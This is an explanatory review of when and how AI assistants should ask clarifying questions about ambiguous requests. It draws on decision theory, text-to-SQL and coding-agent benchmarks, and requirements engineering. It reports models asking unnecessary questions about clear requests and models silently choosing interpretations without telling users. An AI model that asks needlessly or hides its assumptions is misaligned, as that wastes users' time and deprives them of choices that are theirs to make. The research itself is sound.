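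Researchers could test this by adapting the method of matched requests. They could send an assistant one request for species with fewer than five rows in the log, another for species on fewer than 1% of county checklists, and an open request for "the rare species". They could then check whether the assistant's answer to the open request states which property it measured and where it put the cut-off, and whether it tells the user that the assistant chose both. They couldn't require the answer to list every alternative, because there is no limit to the number of possible cut-offs.

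## When to ask, state an assumption or show several answers

An assistant that notices the user has left a choice open can do one of five things. The table shows each of them for the wildlife page, where the assistant's best guess is that "rare" means fewer than five rows in the user's log.

| Option | What the user gets | Cost if the guess is right | Cost if the guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
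| Proceed silently | A list of flagged birds | None | She may rely on the wrong list |
| Proceed and state the definition | The list and a sentence | A few seconds of reading | A correction and a second attempt |
| Show several results | One list for each definition | Time to compare the lists | Little, if one of the lists fits her meaning |
| Offer an adjustable control | The list with a slider or menu | A busier page | A click, if the control covers her meaning |
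| Ask first | A question | A reply and a wait | A reply and a wait |

An assistant can combine these options, for example by stating the definition and adding a slider for the cut-off. It can make a choice without mentioning it if the user would never care, as with the exact shade of a flag. Other choices take only a sentence to state, so the assistant mainly has to decide whether to state a definition and go ahead or stop and ask.

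### When a question is worth its cost

A question takes up some of the user's time, and so does a wrong guess. To compare the two, let *p*ᵢ be the probability that she means definition *i*, and let *L*(*a*, *i*) be her loss if the assistant uses definition *a* when she means *i*. The value of knowing her answer is:

value of asking = min over *a* of Σ *p*ᵢ *L*(*a*, *i*) − Σ *p*ᵢ min over *a* of *L*(*a*, *i*)

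The first term is the expected loss from the best single guess. The second is the expected loss if the assistant knows what she means before it chooses, which is often zero. Decision theorists call the difference the expected value of perfect information. If this value is greater than the loss from asking, the assistant should ask.

Suppose the assistant has a 30% chance of guessing wrong, and a wrong guess means ten minutes of rework. The expected loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3 minutes, so a one-minute question saves two minutes on average. If the chance of error is the same but the rework takes only two minutes, the expected loss is 0.6 minutes, and the assistant should go ahead without asking. With a 30% chance of error, a one-minute question saves time on average if the rework would take more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3 minutes.

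The best guess is sometimes a less probable meaning. Suppose a user asks for the unusual payments in an account. There is a 70% chance that she wants a few highlights and a 30% chance that she is looking for fraud and wants every suspicious payment. The table uses invented figures to show how many minutes she would lose.

| The assistant prepares | She wants highlights | She is looking for fraud | Expected loss |
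|---|---|---|---|
| A short list | 0 | 60 | 18 |
| A long list | 4 | 0 | 2.8 |

If the assistant has to guess, it should prepare the long list, even though she probably wants the short one. A question would therefore save her only 2.8 minutes, so it is worth asking if it takes one minute but not if it takes three.

An assistant can reduce the expected loss from a wrong guess by stating the definition it used. Suppose a manager puts a wrong figure in a budget, discovers it a month later and needs two hours to correct it. If the assistant has a 30% chance of error and doesn't state its definition, the expected loss is 36 minutes. If it states the definition and she notices the problem immediately, she loses only ten minutes, or three minutes on average. But if she skips the definition half the time, the expected loss is 0.3 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 120) = 19.5 minutes, which would justify asking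 her quite a long question first.

A question delays the work more when the user is not there to answer it. If she starts a long task and goes to lunch, an assistant that stops to ask will have no result when she returns. It is usually better to finish the task with a best guess and put the question at the top of the result.

### Definitions that give the same result

When all the possible definitions give the same result, the assistant has little reason to ask which one the user means. For the ten withdrawals discussed earlier, any limit within a wide range flags the same two, so the assistant doesn't need to ask which limit the user would prefer. The formula gives asking a value of zero in this case because all the losses are zero.

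*AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) applies this principle to cases where both the request and the data are uncertain. In one example, a user asks for total revenue when three completed orders add up to $100 and a pending order has no recorded amount.

| Interpretation | Pending order is worth $0 | Pending order is worth $50 |
|---|---|---|
| All orders | $100 | $150 |
| Completed orders only | $100 | $100 |

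If the pending order is worth nothing, the assistant doesn't need to ask whether it counts. If the user says she wants only completed orders, she doesn't need to look up the missing amount.

AskWise runs the possible interpretations on plausible corrected versions of the data. It asks about a choice only after it finds two runs that differ in that choice alone and give different answers. Once all the remaining combinations give the same answer, it returns that answer.

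AskWise was tested on 120 artificial sales tasks. It asked about 0.8 questions per task and was always correct. A system that resolved every choice before running a query asked four questions per task, 79% of them irrelevant to the answer. A system that ran one combination of choices without asking was wrong in 580 of 1,920 trials (30%). AskWise saved the user's time but used more computing time, because it had to run 13 or 14 queries per task. Its perfect score also depends on simulated users who always replied truthfully and on a list of candidates that always included the right one.

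Two definitions that give the same results today may give different results after the data change. Liang and colleagues took 1,206 pairs of queries, each pair representing two interpretations of one question, and swapped two values in a column of the database. In 424 cases (35%), the queries returned the same results before the swap but different results afterwards. The swaps were artificial, so this figure doesn't measure how often the problem occurs in practice. But the owner of the wildlife log keeps adding records, and two definitions of "rare" that flag the same birds now might flag different ones next spring. The assistant should therefore state its definition on the page, even if it had no reason to ask about it.

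### Choosing questions by information gain

When several choices affect the answer, an assistant can start with the question that it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation*, have a model write several candidate queries and give each a probability. Their program compares the text of the queries to find where they differ. It measures the uncertainty among them by entropy:

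*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The expected information gain of a question is the entropy before the user replies minus the average entropy afterwards. One of the paper's examples is the request "List employees who joined after 2020 in sales", which has four candidates.

| Probability | Joining date | Columns | Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | After 1 January 2020 | All | Sales |
| 0.2 | After 1 January 2020 | ID and name | Sales |
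| 0.2 | From 1 January 2021 | All | Sales |
| 0.2 | From 1 January 2021 | ID and name | Sales or marketing |

The initial entropy is 1.92 bits. A question about the department has an 80% chance of leaving the first three candidates, with an entropy of 1.5 bits, and a 20% chance of leaving only the last, with none:

gain = 1.92 − (0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0) = 0.72 bits

The same calculation gives 0.97 bits each for a question about the date and one about the columns, because either would split the probability 60 to 40. After the user replies, the program removes the candidates that don't fit and repeats the process. It stops when one candidate is probable enough or no differences remain.

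The questions about the date and the columns have the same information gain. However, the date affects which employees are on the list, while the columns only affect how much information appears about each one, and a user can easily ignore an extra column. Information gain measures how much a reply would narrow the candidates, but not how much the user would lose from a wrong guess, so it isn't enough to determine whether a question is worth asking. The program also compares the wording of the queries, so it could ask the user to choose between two that return the same rows.

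Qiu and colleagues tested the method with simulated replies on 290 questions from Spider for which the model was less than 70% confident in its best query. The final query was correct 76.6% of the time with the method, compared with 70.1% when the program chose what to ask at random. On Spider 2.0, a harder benchmark, adding the method to four existing systems raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 3.4 percentage points. The comparison with random questions is better evidence for the selection rule, because the gains on Spider 2.0 also include the benefit of getting any answers from the user.

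The method depends heavily on the model's probabilities, which may reflect its habits more than what users mean. The models that Xu and colleagues tested mostly repeated one interpretation when asked several times. Such a model would likely assign high probability to one interpretation, even if users were evenly divided.

#### Training a model to ask

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained a model to decide when to ask and what to ask. Their method, CIGAsk, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different responses and receives rewards for good ones. It gives separate rewards for a correct final answer, useful questions and asking at the right time.

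The reward for a useful question compares how probable the correct answer is with and without the user's reply:

reward = log *P*(correct answer, given the reply) − log *P*(correct answer, without the reply)

These probabilities come from a copy of the model that stays fixed during training, so the standard doesn't change as the model learns. In one example, a user asked for a company's "operating loss carryforward", and the table had figures for 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked for more context, got a restatement of the request and gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant, then answered correctly.

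The other reward is +0.3 when the model asks about an ambiguous request and −0.3 when it fails to. For a clear request, it is −0.3 when the model asks and zero when it answers directly. On PACIFIC, a benchmark of questions about financial tables, the model trained with this reward asked for clarification on 87.3% of ambiguous requests and 26.0% of clear ones, compared with 17.1% and 3.6% for a version trained without it.

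Even with these rewards, more than half of the model's questions could be unnecessary. If about 16% of requests are ambiguous, as in PACIFIC, then out of 1,000 requests the model would ask for clarification on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones (87.3%) and 218 of the 840 clear ones (26%), so 61% of its questions would be about clear requests.

Li and colleagues also tested the original model with a prompt that made it ask a question every time. It scored 0.177 for matching the correct answers, compared with 0.312 when it never asked. This is a reason to be cautious about asking by default, but the model was small and is now old, and the prompt used a fixed template. The questions may have been poor, or the model may have had trouble using the replies.

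CIGAsk trains a model to respond to ambiguity, but asking about an ambiguous request earns the same reward whether a wrong guess would waste two minutes or two hours of the user's time. In training and the main tests, GPT-4o played a cooperative user and was given the intended meaning, so the experiments don't show how the method would work with impatient or confused users.

### Answering each interpretation

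For requests that take little work, an assistant can often avoid a question by giving an answer for each interpretation. Xu and colleagues developed a method for this called Decide-Then-Answer:

1. The model lists the interpretations that the request leaves open and writes each as a complete request. If there is only one, the model answers it and the process ends.
2. Otherwise, the model answers each interpretation in a separate call, up to a maximum of four.
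3. The system runs the queries, drops any that fail and merges identical results.
4. The user sees the first answer, with the others as alternatives.

The third step means that the user doesn't have to compare definitions that give the same result.

The researchers compared the method with giving a single answer, as current data assistants do. The method returned every interpretation more often, by 29 percentage points on the ambiguous questions in AMBROSIA and by 63 points on the open requests in their own test. The 63-point gap is less impressive than it sounds, because a single answer can't include both interpretations and therefore scored zero. The method still failed to return both in 37% of cases.

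In a harder comparison, the method beat a single ordinary prompt that lets the model return several queries by about 14 points on AMBROSIA and 13 on the other test. It also seldom gave users unnecessary alternatives, since it found no open choice in 86% to 90% of the specific requests.

To compare Decide-Then-Answer with asking a clarifying question, the researchers simulated a user who had one meaning in mind. If the assistant's first response didn't include the answer for that meaning, the user stated the meaning in a second turn. Per 100 requests, Decide-Then-Answer needed 35 fewer user turns than asking on AMBROSIA and 41 fewer on the other test. Much of this reduction came from answering first, since a single answer also needed about 20 fewer turns than asking. Showing the alternatives saved another 15 turns on AMBROSIA and 22 on the other test.

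Asking also led to slightly worse final answers. Decide-Then-Answer got the correct final result for 9 more requests per 100 on AMBROSIA and 3 more on the other test. If the first response already contains the right result, the model doesn't have to write another query that might be wrong.

The simulated user always recognized the interpretation it had in mind. A real user might see $2.00 and $1.50 as answers for the average rental price and not know which one she wanted. Counting turns also leaves out reading time. Comparing two numbers is quick, but comparing four lists of birds could easily take longer than answering a clarifying question.

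When a user picks an interpretation, many systems have a model rewrite the whole request to include it. Xu and colleagues leave the request as it is and add the choice as one clause. In their test, this gave the correct result for 80.7% of interpretations, compared with about 72% and 70% for two kinds of rewriting. The rewritten requests usually kept the user's choice but lost another requirement, such as a formula or a column. The user could easily miss the loss, because she would be checking the part she had just been asked about.

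### When showing everything fails

Showing every result becomes impractical when a request leaves several choices open. If each of the seven decisions behind "rare" had only two options, there would be 2⁷ = 128 definitions, and Decide-Then-Answer shows at most four. Xu and colleagues varied only one choice at a time in their tests, which therefore don't show how well the method works when several are open. Cut-offs are a further problem because a short set of lists can't cover every value the user might mean.

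Producing several versions can also be slow. A second query may take less than a second to run, but a second version of a web application could take an hour to build, and the user would then have to test both versions. The assistant can often compare the definitions before it starts building. If they differ only in which birds the page flags, it can show her two short lists and then build one page.

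An assistant can't try one interpretation and correct it later if the action can't be undone. If a manager asks it to email a discount to the company's important customers, it should show her the list of recipients and get her approval first, because it can't take back the offers if she meant a different group. Checking a list is also easier than explaining what "important" means, because she can look for customers who shouldn't be there.

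### Adjustable controls

Programs that answered questions about data handled open choices long before current language models. Xu and colleagues describe NaLIR, a 2014 system that silently resolved "easy" ambiguities but explained its interpretation of "hard" ones and offered alternatives. *DataTone* (Gao, Dontcheva and colleagues, 2015) presented a program that drew a chart and then let the user adjust how it had interpreted the question.

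In one example, a DataTone user exploring data on Olympic athletes types "show me medals for hockey and skating by country". "Hockey" could mean ice hockey or field hockey, "skating" could mean any of three sports, and "medals" could mean the total or a breakdown by gold, silver and bronze. DataTone ranks the possible charts and draws the top one. Below the request, it adds a menu for each of the three unclear words.

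The menus let the user reach many interpretations without looking at all of them. Gao and colleagues point out that three terms with two possible meanings each give eight combinations. Three menus with two entries each cover all eight. As the user makes selections, the program removes options that no longer fit. It also saves her corrections, so if she chooses ice hockey once, she doesn't have to choose it again in her next request.

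Sixteen people tried DataTone and IBM's Watson Analytics, a commercial product that suggested question templates. Fourteen preferred DataTone, and all 16 found its menus easy to use. Participants said they worried less about phrasing a request correctly because they could fix the interpretation afterwards. But the two products differed in many ways, so the preference may not be entirely due to the menus.

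A slider works well for the cut-off on the wildlife page, because the user can move it until the list looks right, even if she never had a number in mind. It won't help if she wants birds that are scarce in the county but the cut-off is based on the number of rows in her log. A menu could offer both meanings, but only if the assistant thought of them and had data for both. The user can therefore correct a choice easily with controls, provided the assistant noticed it was making one.

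A control can also make later requests less clear if the program carries over too much from earlier ones. Someone who chose ice hockey for a chart of winter sports may want field hockey in her next chart. DataTone therefore treats past corrections as preferences that can influence later interpretations but don't determine them.

### Who is responsible for the missing details

Nobody specifies everything in a request, and trying to would be tedious. *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* argues that users and systems share responsibility for completing a request. It draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that cooperative speakers give enough information but not too much. On this view, users may deliberately leave something out to let the system decide.

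The paper describes two kinds of omissions that a system can reasonably fill. Sometimes convention supplies the answer, as when someone asks for the "highest mountain" and means the highest in the world. In other cases, the user leaves the system to choose among reasonable options, as when a request for the relationship between two columns allows more than one measure of correlation. But "What is the average temperature?" gives no place and no good basis for choosing one. The paper calls this an uncooperative request and recommends that the system involve the user instead of guessing.

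This argument explains why good assistants don't ask about everything, but it is hard to apply to "rare". The owner of the log may be happy to let the assistant choose the cut-off but have a definite view on whether "rare" means rare in the county. Her request mentions neither, so the assistant can't tell from it which choice she has left open. She may also not have noticed that the word has several meanings, in which case she can't have delegated the choice.

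According to the paper, systems should disclose how they filled the gaps in a request so that users can intervene. This works whether the user left the decision to the assistant on purpose or by accident.

### Current products and developers' guidelines

Xu and colleagues compared the documentation for three commercial data assistants. Snowflake's Cortex Analyst declines to answer questions it classifies as ambiguous and suggests alternatives. Databricks' Genie asks a clarifying question when the people who set it up have instructed it to, and Microsoft's Fabric data agent also relies on such instructions. When these products answer, they return one interpretation and state it.

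Companies that use these products can therefore influence when their employees get questions. This is useful for problems that someone at the company can anticipate and write an instruction for, such as whether "revenue" includes pending orders. It is less useful for choices nobody foresaw. Xu and colleagues relied on the documentation without testing the products, so actual behaviour may differ.

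OpenAI has also published guidelines on how its models should treat requests. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version includes the rule "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", a guideline that users and developers can change. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* connects this behaviour with helping people make their own decisions, and says models should try to understand the user's goals and clarify uncertain details.

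The October 2025 version of the Model Spec also treats misunderstandings as a safety problem. OpenAI (2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". The spec tells the assistant to consider which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and to ask questions as appropriate. This is close to the expected-loss rule, because the assistant has to consider what depends on an assumption, not only how uncertain the assumption is. Moving the files into a folder would be a safer first step than deleting them, since the user could easily move them back.

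In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith set out Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models. They distinguish helpfulness from "naive instruction-following" and want it to reflect care for people's "deep interests and intentions". For the wildlife page, Claude should therefore consider what the list is for as well as what "rare" could mean. They also want Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them, which is a reason to tell the user about a choice she might want to make herself.

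The constitution generally favours good judgement over strict rules, but it allows for rules when errors would be severe enough to make predictable behaviour critical. Similarly, an assistant could always confirm before deleting files or sending money, but decide for itself whether to ask when formatting a table. Askell and Carlsmith also criticize help that hedges everything, which is a reason not to attach a long list of assumptions to every answer.

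OpenAI's wording is more specific about what the assistant should do, while these passages from the constitution explain more of the reasons. Both leave the model to weigh a possible mistake against the user's time. Neither the Model Spec's "as appropriate" nor the constitution's preference for judgement settles whether a 30% chance of ten minutes' rework justifies a question. The documents describe intended behaviour, and Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude may not always match it. In the tests discussed earlier, models from both companies often made choices without reporting them.

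### The case against frequent questions

An assistant that asked about every ambiguity would ask about most requests. *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* examined 15 collections of questions about data and found that only a small fraction were unambiguous. The paper judged them as requests to search for and analyse data from any source, so some would be clearer to an assistant that already had the right table. Even so, a user who wanted a quick chart would have little patience for questions beforehand about the period, the kind of average and the treatment of missing values.

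Questions also help less if users don't answer them carefully. In the earlier example, with a 30% chance of error and ten minutes of rework, a one-minute question saves two minutes on average if the reply is always right. If one reply in ten leads the assistant to the wrong definition, rework still takes one minute on average, so the question saves only one minute. If one in five does, the question saves nothing. Replies about cut-offs may be especially unreliable, since the user may never have had a number in mind.

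Little direct evidence shows how many questions users will tolerate. The experiments on AskWise, CIGAsk and Decide-Then-Answer all use simulated users, which don't lose patience or quit. Liang and colleagues say that measuring the effort and reliability of real replies would require a user study, and Xu and colleagues plan to study how analysts act when an assistant reports a choice. DataTone was tested with real people, and its results support answering first and making corrections easy. But charts are quick to redraw, so the study doesn't show that people would prefer the same approach for a task that takes an hour.

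For the wildlife page, the assistant might reasonably ask the user whether "rare" means rare in her log or rare in the county. Suppose it thinks the two meanings are equally likely, and that a wrong guess would waste five minutes of her time. Guessing would then waste 2.5 minutes on average, so it is worth taking half a minute to ask. The assistant doesn't need to ask about the cut-off, because she can change that with a slider while she looks at the birds.

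## How to draw a definition out of the user

An assistant that decides to ask needs a question the user can answer. "What do you mean by rare?" may only get the reply "you know, the unusual ones". Software engineers had this problem long before language models, because clients often ask for a program that is "fast" or "user-friendly", and nobody can tell from those words when the program is finished. Requirements engineering, the field that works out what software has to do, has developed ways to turn such words into requirements people can check.

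### Testable requirements

The consultants Suzanne and James Robertson recommend giving every requirement a fit criterion, a measurement that shows whether the finished product meets that requirement. For "user-friendly", the criterion might be that nine out of ten new customers can place an order within three minutes without help.

Tom Gilb, another consultant, divides the measurement into parts. The scale is the quantity and its unit, the meter is the procedure for measuring it, and the target is the level to reach. A team could define a "fast" database like this:

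```
Scale:  seconds between sending a query and seeing the result
Meter:  time 1,000 typical queries during the busiest hour of the week
Target: at least 95% of them take less than two seconds
```

Dividing a definition into a scale, a meter and a target makes disagreements easier to locate. Someone who complains that the database is slow on Sunday nights may accept the scale and the target but want a different meter.

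ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, the international standard for requirements engineering, warns against terms that nobody can verify. These include superlatives such as "best", subjective expressions such as "user friendly", loopholes such as "if possible", and vague adjectives such as "significant", which have the same problem as "rare".

Coding agents make this advice more important. Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* that a colleague told to make a query "fast" will probably ask how fast, under what workload and how to check the result, while an agent may fill in the answers itself. They studied 114 open-source projects whose developers write specifications to guide a coding agent. They scored each project's documents from 0 to 3 on ten qualities, seven of them from the standard, including "unambiguous" and "verifiable". Projects in the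 top third spent 11.8% of their commits (saved changes to the code) on fixing bugs, compared with 20.4% in the bottom third.

This doesn't show that clearer specifications prevent bugs. The top third also had a median of 12.5 contributors, compared with 3 in the bottom third, so larger and better organized teams may explain both results. Claudino and colleagues treat the difference as a hypothesis to test, and their results for bug density were mixed.

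For the wildlife page, a testable version of "flag the rare species" might be:

```
Purpose: choose records to send to the county's bird recorder
Scale:   share of county checklists that include the species
Meter:   count the checklists from the past three years
Target:  flag every species below 1%
```

Anyone with the checklists can now work out which species the page should flag. However, "fewer than five rows in this log" is just as testable, so a definition can be testable and still measure the wrong thing. A fit criterion based on the purpose would be more demanding. For example, it could require that the recorder ask for evidence for at least half of the flagged records.

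### Three ways to ask

The user can fill in some of these lines more easily than others. An assistant can ask her for a definition, ask what the result is for, or show her examples and ask whether the word applies to them.

| Approach | Example | What the reply can settle | When it works badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the definition | "Do you have a rule for which birds count as rare?" | Everything, if a rule exists | She has to invent a rule on the spot |
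| Ask about the purpose | "What will you use the list for?" | The scale, the comparison class and which errors matter | She needs an exact cut-off |
| Show borderline cases | "Would you call this owl rare?" | The cut-off | The assistant has put the birds in the wrong order |

If a company has a written definition of a key account, the model can settle the whole metric with one question. A user who keeps a log of species sightings and has no written rule might say "fewer than ten sightings" because ten is a round number, then find that this flags half the species in her log.

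People can often say what they want something for even if they can't define it. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is an advertisement for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more than the food. Knowing the purpose can also help the assistant choose its next question.

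The user's purpose sometimes suggests a cut-off as well as a scale. If the county recorder has time to check twenty records a month, the page could flag the twenty most surprising ones. Otherwise, examples are usually the easiest way to find a cut-off, because the user can judge a particular bird without thinking about percentages. The assistant needs a scale to rank the birds before it shows her examples, so it should normally ask about the purpose first.

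### Finding a cut-off from borderline cases

Suppose the assistant has ranked 100 species from the rarest to the most common, and the user has one consistent cut-off. She might call anywhere from none to all 100 of them rare, which makes 101 possibilities. Each time she says whether a particular species is rare, her answer can roughly halve the number that remain. Six answers can distinguish at most 2⁶ = 64 possibilities and seven can distinguish 2⁷ = 128, so seven are enough.

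In this example, she would call the first 23 species rare:

| Position of the species in the ranking | Does she call it rare? | Possible number of rare species |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | No | 0 to 49 |
| 25 | No | 0 to 24 |
| 12 | Yes | 12 to 24 |
| 18 | Yes | 18 to 24 |
| 21 | Yes | 21 to 24 |
| 23 | Yes | 23 or 24 |
| 24 | No | 23 |

Computer scientists call this method binary search. It is practical even for long lists, since ranking 1,000 species needs only ten answers. The assistant can then turn the answers into a rule. If species 23 is on 0.9% of county checklists and species 24 is on 1.1%, a cut-off of 1% separates them.

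The questions get harder as they approach the cut-off, because she may have no settled opinion about the birds near it. After four answers in the example, only species 19 to 24 are undecided. The assistant could stop there and show her all six together.

If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all seven are right is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. A wrong answer matters most at the beginning. If she says by mistake that species 50 is rare and answers every later question correctly, the search ends with 50 rare species instead of 23. All her later answers would be "no", which should make the assistant suspicious. It could check by asking about species 35, which the search has classed as rare. Her "no" would contradict her answer about species 50.

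A wrong ranking is harder to notice because her answers may still fit it. Suppose the assistant ranks the six birds from the earlier comparison by their number of rows in her log, but by "rare" she means appearing on fewer than 35% of county checklists. It asks whether the wren (70%), the goldcrest (40%) and the tawny owl (20%) are rare, and she says no, no and yes. These answers fit a cut-off between the owl and the goldcrest, so the page flags only the owl. It misses the grey heron (30%) and the mute swan (25%), which are common in her log but not in the county.

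The assistant would have found the problem by asking about the mute swan, the bird with the most rows. Asking about a bird so far from the cut-off tests the ranking, even though it looks like a waste of the user's time.

The method also becomes much slower when a word depends on several scales. Suppose a manager judges customers by spending and loyalty, each with ten levels, so there are again 100 kinds of customers. Assume only that more spending or more loyalty never makes a customer less important. The line between important and unimportant customers can then take

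20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756

different shapes, and finding the right one takes at least 18 answers instead of seven. The assistant could save questions by assuming that importance is a weighted sum of the two scales. That assumption would be a further choice about what "important" means, and the manager should know about it.

### Training models to ask useful questions

Binary search needs a list and a scale, but many requests have neither. Language models can instead draw out preferences in conversation. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), an early example, prompted models to interview people by asking questions or inventing borderline cases. The replies were often more informative than instructions people wrote themselves.

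Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to choose which questions to ask. They started with detailed descriptions of photographs, hid 1 to 15 details from each, and turned the rest into a short request. The model questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, then wrote its own description. Its reward was the share of hidden details it recovered.

When the model could ask one question per hidden detail, it recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% afterwards. Without questions, both versions recovered about 14%, so the training had improved the model's use of the conversation rather than its guesses. The trained models recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less when they had to decide for themselves when to stop asking.

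The researchers then tested the trained and untrained models with 76 people over 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. An image generator then produced a picture.

| Average per round | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
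| Words in the conversation | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People got closer matches with fewer answers and in less time, though they had more to read and write. The last row compares the final picture with one made from the participant's first prompt, on a scale where identical images score 1. The gain nearly doubled but was small in both cases. The study doesn't show whether people would have been happier with the pictures.

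If the model asked about the colour of a door, the participants could look at the photograph and answer, but the owner of the wildlife log has no correct list of rare birds to check. Pranav M R and colleagues say that their results may not extend to people whose preferences are uncertain or still changing.

This difference may also affect which form of question works best. The trained model seemed to ask fewer yes/no questions than the untrained one. Kasibatla, Rothkopf and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, when they built a tool that asks programmers about their software's design. In early trials, programmers handled yes/no questions with an optional comment better than questions that needed a written reply. People can easily describe a photograph at length, but a programmer who has never considered a decision may find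 it easier to react to a proposal.

### How coding agents recover missing requirements

A request for a whole program can leave out dozens of definitions. Several benchmarks test whether coding agents can recover this missing information. In Ambig-SWE, by Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2026), an agent has to fix a bug in existing software from an incomplete report. It can question a simulated version of the person who reported the bug. The benchmark measures how much information the agent recovers and whether its fix passes the tests.

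*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses larger jobs. Its 100 tasks are based on real projects from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, for which each client had paid at least $4,000. An agent receives an incomplete request and can ask a simulated client, who knows the full requirements, as many questions as it likes. It must then write the software without further help, and it succeeds only if the software passes every test.

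The success rates of nine models ranged from 39% for GLM-5.3 Flash to 67% for GPT-6 Astra. The researchers also tested two of the models with different amounts of information:

| What the agent had | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The incomplete request | 6% | 5% |
| The request and the client's answers | 49% | 39% |
| The complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

Asking helped a lot, but it closed only 62% of the gap for one model and 52% for the other, partly because the agents stopped asking too soon. Across the nine models, the agents had fully uncovered an average of 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements by the end of the conversation, though they could have kept asking.

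The timing of questions mattered too. When the same two models could keep asking while they wrote the code, their success rates fell to 26% and 13%. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents may have confused their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers. They didn't test this explanation, but the result gives an assistant reason to settle a definition before it starts building.

Agents can also learn a requirement and then fail to follow it. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that badly formed data should cause an error, but its program first converted the data into a valid empty list, so the error never occurred.

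Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ICAE-Bench*, also found that information alone was not enough. They turned 480 open-source projects into vague product requests and let each agent ask up to 16 questions. A simulated user could reply only from a fixed set of recorded answers. Claude Opus 4.8 passed the most individual test cases of the six models, at 38.2%. GPT-5.5 recovered more of the hidden requirements than Claude (73.7% compared with 69.6%) but passed slightly fewer tests (37.2%).

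The researchers varied the number of questions on a subset of 50 smaller projects, using GLM-5.1. The pass rate rose from 22.9% with eight questions to 37.4% with 16. With 24 questions the agent recovered more requirements, but the pass rate fell to 34.4%. The drop may be chance, since the subset is small, but the extra questions didn't produce another large improvement.

When Peng and colleagues gave the agent files with sample inputs and the expected outputs, the pass rate rose from 37.4% to 61.8%. The agent could have obtained the same examples by asking, and it recovered slightly fewer requirements when it had the files. The files probably helped by letting it run the examples and correct its own mistakes. This is also a reason to ask a user for examples with known answers, such as a bird that the page must never flag.

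The simulated users in these benchmarks have fixed requirements and can look up the answers, but real clients may not. In the original Upwork conversations, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came out in the first quarter of the conversation. The timing doesn't show whether clients already knew the remaining requirements or worked them out during the conversation.

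### When seeing results changes the definition

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes people working out what they wanted as they went along. Nine professionals who build products with language models tried a tool called EvalGen. Most used it to judge how well a model had extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. They chose criteria for a good answer and graded some of the answers, and EvalGen then looked for automatic checks that matched their grades.

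The participants needed criteria to grade the answers, but grading changed their criteria. The researchers call this criteria drift. Some participants wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of mistake. Others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two participants had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, such as "Nike". After seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. They may have realized that the first rule was too strict for their purpose, or lowered their standards to fit what the model could do.

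Grading also revealed that a criterion could mean different things to different people. Two participants wanted no hashtags in the answers, but one wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" altogether and the other wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same code, which looked for the symbol and suited only the second participant.

Criteria drift is a problem for the search with borderline cases, which assumes that the cut-off stays in one place. One participant twice gave an answer a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades. Consistent answers are therefore weak evidence that a user has a stable definition, and a contradiction isn't always a mistake. If the owner of the log says that species 20 is rare and later that species 15 isn't, the assistant should ask whether she has changed her mind before discarding either answer.

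Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, tested the idea outside software. They asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services to write criteria for judging a model's answers. Participants wrote their criteria after reading only the prompt, then revised them after reading three answers. Five language models did the same.

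The human participants again changed their criteria, and some of the changes were clearly useful. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet after an answer recommended it. But people also began to ask for things the answers happened to contain, such as bulleted lists and an encouraging tone. The criteria from experts, ordinary users and models became more alike, because all of them were reacting to the same answers. The study had no group that revised its criteria without seeing answers, so some of the changes may have come from thinking about the criteria a second time.

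### Discovering a definition or creating one

Sometimes the user already knows the answer to the assistant's question. The owner of the log knows which county she lives in, and the people in the photograph study could look up the colour of the door. But if the log's owner has no cut-off for "rare" in mind, the assistant can only help her settle on one that she still accepts after seeing what that cut-off flags.

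If the user partly creates the definition during the conversation, the assistant's suggestions can become part of it. One programmer in the study of Aporia would normally have rejected a limit of three reviewers per paper, but accepted it because Aporia pointed out that the existing code already had one. Another admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions. In the study of EvalGen, eight of the nine participants were pleased to find that the suggested criteria reflected what they wanted, but the study can't show whether the suggestions matched what participants already wanted or whether participants adopted them on sight.

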